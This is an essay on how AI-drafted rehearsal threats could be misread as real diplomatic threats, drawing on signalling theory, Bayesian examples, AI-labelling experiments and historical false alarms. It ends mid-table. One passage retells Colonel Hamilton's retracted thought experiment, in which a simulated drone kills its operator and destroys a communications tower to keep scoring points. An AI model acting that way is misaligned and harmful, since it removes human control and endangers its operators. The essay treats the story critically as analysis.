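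### The objection that an AI's joke is too cheap to matter

On the more pessimistic view of cheap talk, a rational rival should ignore an AI's joke. An assistant can write threats with little effort, none of them binds the ministry, and producing one is equally easy for a ministry that would sink the boats and one that wouldn't. The joke should therefore have almost no chance of changing a sensible rival's estimate of whether the ministry would sink the boats, and the other steps in the argument for concern hardly matter.

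This is right in many cases. If a bored user goads a ministry's public chatbot into threatening a neighbouring country and posts the whole exchange, that country has no more reason to alert its navy than it would after a crank call.

But the argument holds only if the neighbour knows that a strategic sender freely chose the words for their effect on the neighbour. In Fearon's model, A learns nothing from B's announcement because A knows exactly why B made it. A neighbour that finds the patrol-boat line in a leaked or intercepted email has no such reason to discount it, because the line seems to be what officials say to each other in private. The neighbour may treat it as an index, meaning evidence that it believes the ministry didn't or couldn't manipulate, and trust it more than an official note in the same words. That would be a mistake, but not one caused by naivety about cheap talk.

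The objection also assumes that talk between these two governments carries no information to begin with. Where diplomacy does work, the receiver may believe a stray message because the real ones are credible. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) adds errors to Sobel and Crawford's model. With some fixed probability, the receiver gets a random message instead of the one the sender chose, and can't tell the difference. If one "vital" in five from the minister with two words is an accident that reveals nothing about θ, and he keeps to the same cut, the neighbour should lower its choice only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.62. Ignoring the message altogether, which would mean choosing 0.5, makes sense only if almost every "vital" is an accident.

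Blume and colleagues found that a small amount of noise can improve communication for almost any level of bias. This offers little reassurance here, because both sides in their model know how often errors happen and what they look like. The neighbour doesn't know how often the ministry's assistants have played an angry minister this year, or how many of those lines have leaked.

Ignoring a message is also risky. Suppose an escort for the patrol boats costs 1, losing them costs 100, and the escort would prevent the loss. The neighbour should then send the escort if it thinks the chance of an attack is above one in a hundred. A government just below that threshold needs only a little evidence to cross it, and it may remember what happened to the Germans who dismissed Russia's warnings as bluster.

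### What happened when AI made writing cheap

Readers can discount a message that took little effort to write only if they know that it did. Until recently, a fluent, well-informed paragraph about patrol routes and treaty rights was weak evidence of seriousness, because it suggested that somebody competent had spent time on it. Nobody seems to have measured how language models have affected this kind of evidence in diplomacy, but economists have measured their effect in hiring, where a good application used to show that the applicant had made an effort.

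Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a price. The data cover 61,000 job postings and 2.7 million applications between 2021 and 2024, according to Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before AI writing tools spread, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on a site where bids ran from $30 to $250. High scores also predicted that the worker would finish the job. After the tools spread, employers valued tailored proposals much less, and the scores no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones even tended to come from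 workers who had spent less time on them.

To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals reveal nothing. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from the simulation, though Stafford presents them as changes that took place on the site. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also examined freelance applications, likewise found that AI made cover letters less informative, but it found no evidence that this affected wages or the number of jobs filled. It warns that the harm could be worse in markets where employers have fewer credible alternatives to the letter.

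A cleaner test of what readers do comes from an experiment in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), which had 343 people write job applications or start-up pitches, half of them in a field they knew and half in one they didn't. They wrote each one unaided and could then improve it with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing read eight pitches each and estimated whether each writer was a real expert, making 6,440 evaluations in all.

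With ChatGPT available, the pitches got better and more alike, and evaluators' errors in spotting experts rose by 4% to 9%. The effect was modest, and Cowgill and colleagues couldn't distinguish it from zero on the simplest measure, the average squared error. The evaluators also offered 6% to 9% more for a costlier check, such as a background investigation. But among writers from countries where English isn't the main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and some evidence suggests that this made the experts easier to spot.

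The evaluators put the average chance that a writer was an expert at 45% with or without ChatGPT, so the polish didn't mislead them. But the experimenters had told them which writers could use it, and a counterpart reading a forwarded paragraph isn't told this. Cowgill and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes everyone knows whether AI is available, which may not describe recent years, when some readers may not realise that senders are using it.

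If the pattern carries over to diplomacy, polished AI text should be most dangerous while readers still take polish as a sign of effort, and less dangerous as they stop doing so. The objection would become more accurate over time, at least for text whose seriousness readers had judged by its quality. This change wouldn't make the patrol-boat line less alarming, because that line is alarming for where it came from and a human could write it in ten seconds.

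If governments learn to ignore each other's words, they may ask for stronger proof of threats, just as the evaluators were willing to pay more for background checks. A government that means what it says may then have to mobilise troops or make public vows to be taken seriously. Fearon warned in 1995 that such signals can raise the risk of war, since the actions that best demonstrate resolve are often the ones that could start one.

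### Costly signals in AI policy

Governments also need to convince each other of their intentions about AI itself, such as keeping limits on an army's autonomous weapons. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank on security and technology, recommends costly signals for this and adds two mechanisms to Fearon's two. The last column of the table applies all four to the strait.

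| Mechanism | When the sender pays | An AI example from CSET | An example in the strait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models | The prime minister vows on television to keep the strait open. |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens | Large investments in testing facilities | The navy sails to the strait. |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing checks on AI systems | The government keeps ships there for years. |
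| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover some | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret | The government builds a harbour that merchant ships will later pay to use. |

CSET's advice also helps with jokes and rehearsals, though it wasn't written about them. If a ministry always backs its real threats with a costly signal, its neighbours can learn that a statement without one is probably not a real threat. This takes years of consistent behaviour, and it fails if the ministry makes even a few serious threats in words alone, as Germany did in 1876. The brief also notes that some signals are unintentional and that some become costly by accident, as the patrol-boat line would if the neighbour published it.

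CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* proposes that governments include costly signals in tabletop exercises, in which officials play through an imagined crisis, and hold some of these exercises with competitor nations as well as allies. Officials from both sides could then learn, before a real crisis, which moves the other side would take as a serious threat. The exercises would also produce many hypothetical threats, but officials from the other side would be present and would know that the threats were part of the exercise.

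## How a counterpart judges whether a message is serious

*The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, distinguishes signals from indices. A signal is something a sender says or does to shape an observer's opinion, whereas an index is evidence that the observer thinks the sender didn't manipulate. A minister's speech about his strong navy is a signal, and the number of warships in the harbour is closer to an index. A neighbouring state that trusts a leaked email more than an official note is treating the email as closer to an index.

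Jervis drew on Goffman's early work on how people manage the impressions they make to study Schelling's question of how rivals make threats credible, according to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*. Signals can be easy to send, while indices are too hard to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. Students of animal behaviour make a similar distinction. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signaling*, a signal changes what others do in a way that benefits the signaller, whereas a cue is useful to others without being intended for them. An injured deer's limp, for instance, is a cue to a wolf that the deer will be easy prey.

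To a neighbour, a line from a leaked rehearsal looks like something revealed unintentionally, as a deer's limp reveals an injury. This makes the objection that an AI's joke takes too little effort to matter much weaker.

### Why a leaked rehearsal can still mislead

Evidence of a plan is good only if nobody arranged it for the observer and it depends on whether the plan exists. The limp meets both conditions as evidence of an injury, because the injury causes it. The patrol-boat line meets only the first. It came from the official's instruction to play an angry minister, and she would have got much the same line whether or not the real minister planned to sink anything.

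Observers often disagree about the second condition. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) gives the example of social unrest in a rival state. Someone who thinks that leaders start wars to distract their citizens will treat unrest as an index of aggression, since a government is unlikely to stage riots against itself. Someone who rejects that theory will learn nothing about foreign policy from the same riots. The neighbour's theory about the email is that officials' private writing reflects what they know. That is often a sensible theory about people, but an assistant can write fluently about a minister's intentions without any information about them.

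The first condition can fail too, because leaks can be staged. In 1943 British intelligence left a corpse in the sea off Spain with a briefcase of letters, including a private note from one senior general to another. The letters implied that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia instead of Sicily, and the Germans believed them. The general had written his note himself, so checking the handwriting would not have exposed the trick. The note was false rather than playful, and it persuaded its readers because it seemed private.

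A ministry could do the same with a "leaked" rehearsal, and a language model would make it easy to surround the threat with a hundred dull, plausible emails. A neighbour that knows this should trust leaks less, but it can't ignore them all because some are real.

### Putting numbers on the neighbour's estimate

Under Bayes' rule, how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the feared thing is true than if it is false.

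Suppose that before seeing the line, the neighbour thinks there is a 2% chance that the ministry has decided to sink its boats if the strait closes. It also thinks a ministry with such a plan would let slip a text like this 30% of the time, and a ministry without one 1% of the time. Now imagine 1,000 ministries in this position.

1. Twenty of them have a plan, and 30% of those, or 6, let slip a threatening text.
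2. The other 980 have no plan, and 1% of those, or about 10, let slip a similar text.
3. Of the roughly 16 texts that the neighbour could be looking at, 6 come from a ministry with a plan. The estimate therefore rises from 2% to 6/15.8, or about 38%.

Now suppose the neighbour knows that the ministry's assistant often rehearses threats, so that a ministry without a plan would produce and leak such a text 20% of the time. The 980 peaceful ministries then account for 196 texts. Only 6 of the 202 texts come from a ministry with a plan, so the estimated chance of a plan is about 3%. The wording of the text and the neighbour's initial suspicion are the same in both cases.

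Whether a 3% chance of attack is enough to act on depends on how much worse it is to be caught by surprise than to put the navy on alert. If it is 20 times as bad, and an alert would prevent the surprise, then an alert is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above one in 20, or 5%. The threshold in the earlier escort example was one in a hundred because the loss there was 100 times as bad as the precaution. A neighbour that puts the chance at 38% should therefore go on alert, and one that puts it at 3% should not.

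The totals for the 1,000 ministries confirm this. If rehearsals are rare, the loss is 16 from responding to all 16 texts and 6 × 20 = 120 from ignoring them. If rehearsals are common, the loss from responding to all 202 texts rises to 202, while the loss from ignoring them is still 120.

If a neighbour believes that rehearsals are rare when they are common, it orders 202 alerts, 196 of them against ministries that planned nothing. Its reasoning is sound, and its only error is an outdated figure for harmless texts. A rough figure would be enough, because with the other numbers unchanged, the neighbour should stay calm as long as it puts the chance of a harmless text above about 12%.

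Ministries could therefore prevent some false alarms by telling their neighbours that staff routinely rehearse threats with AI. But leaked texts would then also become poor evidence of real plans, and a neighbour that sensibly ignored all 202 texts would miss the 6 it should have feared.

The table shows how the estimate changes with other assumptions.

| What the neighbour assumes | Chance of a plan beforehand | Chance of the text if there is a plan | Chance of the text if there is none | New estimate | Alert? |
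|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsals are rare | 2% | 30% | 1% | 38% | Yes |
| Rehearsals are rare, but one peaceful ministry in twenty stages a leak | 2% | 30% | 6% | 9% | Yes |
| Rehearsals are common | 2% | 30% | 20% | 3% | No |
| Rehearsals are common, including at ministries with a plan | 2% | 44% | 20% | 4% | No |
| Rehearsals are common, and ministries with a plan guard their email | 2% | 10% | 20% | 1% | No |
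| Rehearsals are common, and relations are tense | 4% | 30% | 20% | 6% | Yes |

The fourth row corrects a small flaw in the basic example by accounting for the fact that a ministry with a real plan also rehearses for ordinary reasons. Those rehearsals leak too, which makes the text slightly better evidence of a plan. In the fifth row, the neighbour is less worried after reading a threat. This fits Trager's point that highly resolved governments may keep quiet. If the most dangerous ministries are also the most discreet, a careless leak is mild evidence that the ministry isn't one of them.

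In the last row, the neighbour knows all about the rehearsals but still goes on alert, because a bad week has doubled its initial suspicion from 2% to 4%. Knowing how often the assistant plays a minister therefore protects the neighbour least in a crisis, when a false alarm would do the most damage.

The calculation also counts the text as one piece of evidence. If the neighbour receives the same line from an intercepted email, a friendly embassy and a journalist, it has still learned only that one such text exists. But the neighbour may mistake the three copies for three separate reports. Counting the line three times would raise the 3% estimate to about 6%, which is over the threshold.

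The biggest simplification is the assumption that an alert only costs money. The ministry would see the neighbour's navy preparing and might prepare its own, which could make a clash more likely. The neighbour could also ask what the line meant before acting. Both considerations favour a threshold above 5%, although a government that fears an attack within hours may not have time to ask.

### What worried the White House over Berlin

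Foreign ministry officials don't have to reason this way, and researchers have used archives to find out what governments responded to in practice. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) examines more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin. It compares how much Soviet actions, public statements and private statements affected American views of Soviet resolve.

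Katagiri and Min used State Department telegrams reporting what Soviet officials had said privately, and an American intelligence service's translations of public broadcasts and press releases. They used White House papers to see how American leaders interpreted these statements. Katagiri and Min read a sample of passages and marked those in which Soviet officials expressed, or American leaders perceived, a Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin, then trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They also found reports of 91 hostile acts in the *New York Times*, mostly cases in which military convoys or transports were held up.

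In an April 2018 draft, Katagiri and Min estimated that one more hostile act eventually increased the number of White House documents that expressed concern by 12% to 16%. One more threatening private statement from a senior Soviet official eventually increased it by 5% to 8%. They could not distinguish the effect of public statements from zero.

The weak effect of words supports doubts that a stray AI threat would matter. But private words ranked above public ones, which contradicts the idea that threats are most credible when leaders make them in front of an audience. Katagiri and Min attribute this ranking to noise in public statements, which are so numerous and address so many audiences at once that a foreign government struggles to tell which are meant for it. Private statements are fewer and more direct.

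The patrol-boat line is private, which might make it more believable, and it is in the minister's voice. In the Berlin data, a private statement from a senior official had about three times the effect of an average private statement. A neighbour that attributed the line to the minister would probably take it more seriously than one that attributed it to an unknown staff member.

This comparison has limits. Soviet officials addressed their private statements to Americans and expected them to be reported to Washington, whereas the rehearsal was not addressed to anyone abroad. Katagiri and Min also relied on timing, assuming that if threats and White House concern rose in the same week, the threats contributed to the concern. And an average over thousands of statements is weak evidence about a single dramatic one.

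The Berlin crisis began in November 1958, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly gave the Western powers six months to leave the city. The draft cites the historian Vladislav Zubok's conclusion that this ultimatum was "ninety percent improvisation". Yet 17 days later the Soviet Union sent the same terms in a formal diplomatic note. An American analyst who correctly guessed that Khrushchev was improvising, and dismissed the threat for that reason, would have been wrong about Soviet policy by the end of the month.

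Governments can also misread signals that take a major military effort to send. In October 1973 the Nixon administration put American forces on worldwide alert to deter the Soviet Union from intervening in the war between Israel and Egypt. The alert puzzled Soviet leaders, and many of them concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. They had failed to recognize a serious warning, which is the reverse of the error in the strait.

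### Why two readers reach different conclusions

Yarhi-Milo studied how American leaders judged Soviet intentions during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term, and how British leaders judged Nazi Germany's intentions before the Second World War. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She found that political leaders tended to rely on vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, and sometimes neglected costly signals. Intelligence agencies concentrated on weapons and forces, which they had long experience counting.

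A short threat to sink particular boats is much more vivid than a table of ship movements. If Yarhi-Milo's pattern holds, the threat would strike the neighbour's prime minister more than it would her intelligence service, which would first check whether any of the ministry's warships had left port. The neighbour may therefore be more likely to overreact if the prime minister reads the email before the intelligence service does.

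Experiments suggest that leaders give costly signals some weight. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both tying hands and sinking costs changed the politicians' assessments of a country's resolve, as the theory predicts. But how credible they found the signals varied with their general views on foreign policy, not with their military or political experience. So a ministry can't assume that an experienced counterpart will read its signals correctly.

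Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, found in three experiments that senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs to show it, but that receivers backed down less often than the senders expected. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Knesset result, because the politicians reported what they believed, while Quek's receivers had to decide whether to back down. A person may believe an opponent is resolved and still refuse to yield.

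*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals of Iran's good intentions had the most effect on the people who needed reassurance least, so they pushed opinions further apart. If officials react in the same way, a ministry's proof that the patrol-boat line came from a rehearsal will do most to reassure those who already doubted the threat.

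None of this requires stupidity. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) proposes that people's existing theories shape their reading of evidence more when the evidence is ambiguous and when they hold the theories confidently. A threat without its frame is very ambiguous. Suppose two of the neighbour's analysts both start with a 2% chance of a plan. One thinks that peaceful ministries hardly ever write such things, so she uses the 1% figure and arrives at 38%. Her colleague thinks that officials often type nonsense into chatbots, so he uses 20% and arrives at 3%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and they can't tell from the email which of them is right about ministries.

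Jervis's later book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) gives a reason to expect more mistakes like the first analyst's. He argued that governments tend to see each other as more centralised and coordinated than they are. Someone who sees the ministry this way will find it hard to believe that one official's practice session could produce a threat of war and that a colleague could forward it by accident.

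### When readers know that AI wrote the message

Readers might take the line less seriously if they knew an AI had written it. Two experiments have tested how knowing this affects people's judgements, though neither used threats between governments.

In the first, Ayman Alhammad, Christopher Etheridge and Cameron Piercy gave 447 journalism and communication students a press release from an invented chocolate company whose bars had made customers ill. Some students read that a spokesman called Chris Smith had written it, and others that an AI system had. The wording was otherwise identical. Dolan (2025), in *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses*, reports average ratings on a seven-point scale:

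| What students rated | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the author | 4.40 | 4.11 |
| Credibility of the message | 4.82 | 4.38 |
| Reputation of the company | 4.84 | 4.49 |

The AI label lowered all three ratings, but by less than half a point. Whether the release was informative, sympathetic or apologetic made no significant difference.

The second experiment comes closer to threats because it included hostile messages. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI label makes people think worse of a sender or only makes the message weaker evidence about them. Participants imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend, John, and then read a message from him. Some also saw a note saying that parts of the message "were written with the help of AI".

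In the first of two studies, 119 participants read either an apology or a message blaming them for the event's failure. They rated how likely a warm person and a cold person were to write that way. Khadpe and colleagues divided the first rating by the sum of the two. A score of 0.5 means that readers can't infer from the message which kind of person John is, just as the neighbour could infer nothing from the patrol-boat line if ministries with and without a plan were equally likely to produce it. Without the label, the apology scored 0.75 and the blame 0.39, but both scored 0.50 with it.

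In the second study, 280 participants rated John's warmth on a seven-point scale. The label lowered his rating from 5.59 to 4.76 when he thanked them and from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologised. The label made no significant difference when he bragged or blamed them. When asked why John had used AI, participants mostly suggested that he needed help with the words or was lazy. They seldom suggested that he had bad intentions.

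Khadpe and colleagues conclude that AI labels dampen both friendly and hostile messages. The evidence is strong for friendly messages but weaker for hostile ones. In the first study, the change in the blame message's score was not statistically significant, and in the second, the small rise in warmth could easily be due to chance. The results count against the idea that an AI label always makes a sender look worse, but they don't establish the finding that would apply to a threat, which is that a label makes a hostile message much milder.

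A threat also differs from blame in what the reader needs to know. John's friend wants to know whether he is kind, while the neighbour wants to know whether the navy will shoot. A cold minister who let a machine choose his words could still give the order. Khadpe and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which arguments were equally persuasive with or without an AI label, even though the same people trusted an AI source less. A neighbour might likewise distrust the assistant and still worry about what it wrote. These experiments don't address the credibility of threats that a machine would carry out automatically.

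Bayes' rule also suggests that knowing AI wrote a line should reassure the neighbour only if ministries are more likely to use AI for rehearsals than for real messages. If a government drafts its real notes with AI, its neighbours have no reason to dismiss a text because AI wrote it. The neighbour needs to know what the official asked the AI to write, which the label "written with the help of AI" doesn't show. Labels may also change how people read unlabelled messages.

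The experiments apply more directly to what the ministry does afterwards. Once the neighbour has protested, the ministry has to explain that the line came from a rehearsal, and probably apologise. In both experiments, messages like these lost credibility or warmth when readers believed AI had helped write them. An apology drafted by the ministry's assistant would therefore be a poor way to persuade the neighbour that the assistant's earlier words were not serious. A telephone call from the minister would probably work better.

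## Human jokes, drills and test messages that were taken for real

People took jokes, drills and test messages for real long before chatbots could write them. In some cases, there are good records of what the readers did and how they learned the truth. As far as anyone knows, AI wrote none of the messages below.

### Reagan's joke and a signal from Vladivostok

On 11 August 1984, Reagan joked about bombing Russia while testing a microphone before his Saturday radio speech. Two networks picked up the sound check but didn't broadcast it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984). The New Zealand paper The Press explained in *‘Off the record’ remark recorded* (1984) that the networks had agreed to treat such remarks as off the record, but newspaper reporters had not. When the story came out, a White House spokesman refused to confirm or deny it, instead of saying that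 the president had been joking. Reagan later called the remark "a satirical blast" at people who painted him as a warmonger, according to a news report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

The Soviet government protested through its news agency, TASS, which issued a statement on 15 August, four days after Reagan joked that bombing would begin in five minutes. The next day the Soviet diplomat Ovinnikov (1984), in *Letter dated 16 August 1984 from the Charge d'Affaires a.i*, asked the UN to circulate the statement as an official document. No bombing had followed the joke, so Moscow probably already knew that Reagan hadn't meant it. The joke still did him some damage, though his critics understood that he was joking. Those at home and abroad who already thought him a reckless "cowboy" took it as further evidence, according to a history page by EUCOM, the US military command for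 Europe.

The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun claimed that on 15 August the Soviet Far Eastern Army sent a coded signal from Vladivostok saying that it was going to war with the United States, then withdrew it 30 minutes later. American forces in Japan and the Japanese authorities went on high alert, according to a later *News In Brief* from The Christian Science Monitor. Michael Barnes, an American congressman, attributed the signal to "a wayward operator", and the United States never saw any preparations for an attack.

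If the story is accurate, the only people who readied forces that week were reacting to an intercepted Soviet message. They had some reason to treat it as evidence of Soviet intentions because it wasn't addressed to them. It is unclear whether Reagan's joke had anything to do with the message. The operator who sent it might have been answering with another joke, running a drill or breaking the rules.

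### Test data on NORAD's screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack. The data came from a simulation. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president. The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD concluded that no attack was under way eight minutes after the data first appeared, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

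*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, shows that NORAD's 1979 false alarm began when simulation data being used to test its computers moved onto the live warning display. Newspapers had wrongly reported that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff couldn't reproduce the fault. Twelve days after the alarm, the military aide Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the defence secretary's explanation added very little to what they already had.

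The best-known story about the alarm involves Brzezinski. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but the journalist Eric Schlosser places them in June 1980, when a faulty 46-cent chip put 2s where there should have been zeros in NORAD's routine messages. The messages reported 2 missiles and then 200, so Gates's figures look more like the result of that fault than of a scripted attack. The June alarm was therefore a factual error and didn't involve a drill.

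The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the November alarm and wrote secretly to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders especially worried him. The Pentagon drafted a reply that called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", which the State Department adviser Marshall Shulman thought gratuitously insulting. Moscow called the reply unsatisfactory. The Carter administration could easily have given a true and friendly explanation, but it turned the matter into another quarrel.

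Test data got into the live system twice more in March 1980, but this time no forces moved. On 5 March a computer at a radar site matched a simulated target to a real one. On 6 March a switch in Australia was in the wrong position. The two memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) differ on whether the operator misplaced it or obeyed a mistaken order. The organisers of the second test had notified every user 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights and put everyone on a shared voice line. NORAD convened a conference four minutes after the order to throw the switch, and dismissed the warning.

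As in November, nothing in the data on either occasion showed that it was a test, but in March the people reading it already knew. Two incidents can't prove that advance notice made the difference, since generals were supervising both tests and everybody at NORAD remembered November. Still, this is the closest historical comparison between people who knew they were reading test data and people who didn't.

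### How Hawaii's drill came to include "this is not a drill"

At 8:05 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's Emergency Management Agency began an unannounced missile drill during a shift change, according to MPR News (2018). He telephoned the officers coming on duty and played them a recording. A few minutes later, a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, ending "THIS IS NOT A DRILL," went out to phones, televisions and radios across the state.

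The agency first said that an employee had picked the wrong item from a menu. Investigators from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, found that he had chosen the live alert on purpose because he believed a missile was coming. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, told the commissioners that the investigators had interviewed the agency's staff in Honolulu and watched a demonstration of its alert software.

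The recorded call that started the Hawaii drill contained both drill wording and the warning for a real attack. It began and ended with "exercise exercise exercise", the emergency-alert specialist Botterell (2018) noted in *HI Alert*, citing the preliminary findings. But the body included the text that the agency would send to the public in a real attack, including "this is not a drill", according to the FCC official McGinnis (2018) in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*. The supervisor had departed from the agency's procedure by playing a script that mixed the standard drill wording with other phrases, the Associated Press reported in *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills*.

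Of the cases here, this one most closely resembles the patrol-boat rehearsal. The message was marked as an exercise only at its beginning and end, so anyone who caught only the middle heard what sounded like a genuine warning. The other officers on duty understood that it was an exercise. In its final report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser quotes in *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the FCC blames "a failure to hear and/or properly understand the instructions". The employee could have missed the word "exercise", or heard both phrases and believed the wrong one. Making "exercise" more prominent would help with the first problem, but to fix the second, the agency would have to remove the contradiction. The FCC did advise against using "this is not a drill" in drills.

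Asking a colleague would have prevented the alert, but no rule required a second person to approve it. Broadcasters and phone companies relayed it within seconds because the system gives them no discretion to question a message. According to the summary of the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False*, the agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alert was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels as the alert. The agency's checklist had no step for correcting a false alert.

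### Did Moscow mistake Able Archer 83 for an attack?

In the Able Archer 83 exercise of November 1983, NATO headquarters practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. In the script, Soviet troops had invaded Norway and were crossing into West Germany. Actual relations between NATO and the Soviet Union were also bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe.

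The story that the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 nearly caused a war began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. He said that his superiors feared NATO was using the exercise to hide a real first strike. The fear had some basis, since the Soviet Union had itself used exercises as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on Gordievsky. The National Security Archive (2025) published a 1989 report by Leonard Perroots, who was the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe during the exercise. Perroots wrote that American intercepts showed a Soviet air army on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". After more than 75 interviews, a presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the Soviets were "genuinely worried". NATO had also changed its message formats for the 1983 exercise and added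 simulated increases in alert level, so listeners who knew the earlier exercises heard something new. In February 1984 a Soviet General Staff journal published a complaint that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for a large attack.

The historian Miles searched the East German and Czechoslovak archives for *The War Scare That Wasn't* and found a much calmer reaction to the exercise. East German officers knew the script beforehand. Their report stated that the nuclear escalation served the aims of the exercise and didn't reflect how NATO saw the real situation, which is how NATO wanted them to read it. A spy inside NATO headquarters told them he saw no sign of war preparations. Soviet listeners also monitored the circuits NATO would use to release nuclear weapons and thought they would recognise a real order.

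Miles's best evidence is the timing. The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise's script turned to nuclear weapons, when anyone who feared a hidden strike would have been most afraid. Six days later the Soviet leadership met and discussed domestic business, although it had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down.

One explanation for Gordievsky's belief that Moscow was close to panic is that the KGB required its officers abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The reports went to a project called RYaN, which looked for signs of a surprise attack, such as unusually full car parks and the mass slaughter of livestock. Moscow could therefore receive a rumour without learning that the officer who reported it had doubts. Miles thinks Gordievsky misinterpreted reports of this kind.

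The National Security Archive (2018) rejects the label "non-crisis", citing the military reactions and RYaN itself. Miles has a much stronger case than his opponents on whether Soviet leaders considered striking first, because they have no Soviet document showing that the leaders did. His case is weaker on the air bases. The KGB's archives remain closed, and retired generals have reasons to deny that they were frightened. Miles interprets the alerts as a routine show of readiness, while Perroots interpreted them as a sign of fear. Both could be right if some commanders were more nervous than the politicians.

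Perroots may have done the most to limit the danger, because he saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert level. Two senior CIA staff later wrote that, without better warning from Washington, another officer in his place might have recommended an alert, with serious consequences. In 2025 the State Department removed Perroots's report from its official history, four years after publishing it there.

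### A thought experiment and an online taunt

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said the drone killed its human operator, who kept forbidding it to fire, and that after it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the event, published his remarks, and the press reported them as an account of a real test that had gone wrong.

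The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. A human officer told the story, and no AI had produced any of it. Hamilton himself left out that it was hypothetical, telling it in the past tense, and his job made it believable. Reporters knew whom to ask, so the correction took only days. No government is known to have acted on the story.

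The exchange between Donald Trump and Dmitry Medvedev in the summer of 2025 is harder to classify. Medvedev, a former president of Russia and now deputy chairman of its Security Council, wrote online that each of Trump's ultimatums over Ukraine was a step towards war with America. Trump told him to watch his words. Medvedev then reminded him of the "Dead Hand", a semi-automatic Soviet system for launching a nuclear strike if the country's leaders were cut off. On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines into "appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's remarks were more than words.

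That last condition suggests that Trump didn't take the taunt for a plan. He said he was guarding against a small chance, as the neighbour does when it sends an escort with its patrol boats. It also isn't clear that Medvedev was being playful, since his post may have been a deliberately deniable threat.

It is also unclear how much Trump did, because he didn't say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered, and outsiders couldn't see whether they moved. Russia largely treated the announcement as more talk. A Kremlin spokesman said American submarines were already on duty and asked everyone to be careful with nuclear rhetoric.

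### When readers acted and when they only protested

| Case | Second source | Time to check | Existing tension | Speaker's rank | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Satellites and radars | Minutes | Considerable | None, a computer display | Aircraft launched; Soviet protest |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Spies, intercepts, past exercises | Days | High | Military staff | Alerts at some Soviet bases, for disputed reasons |
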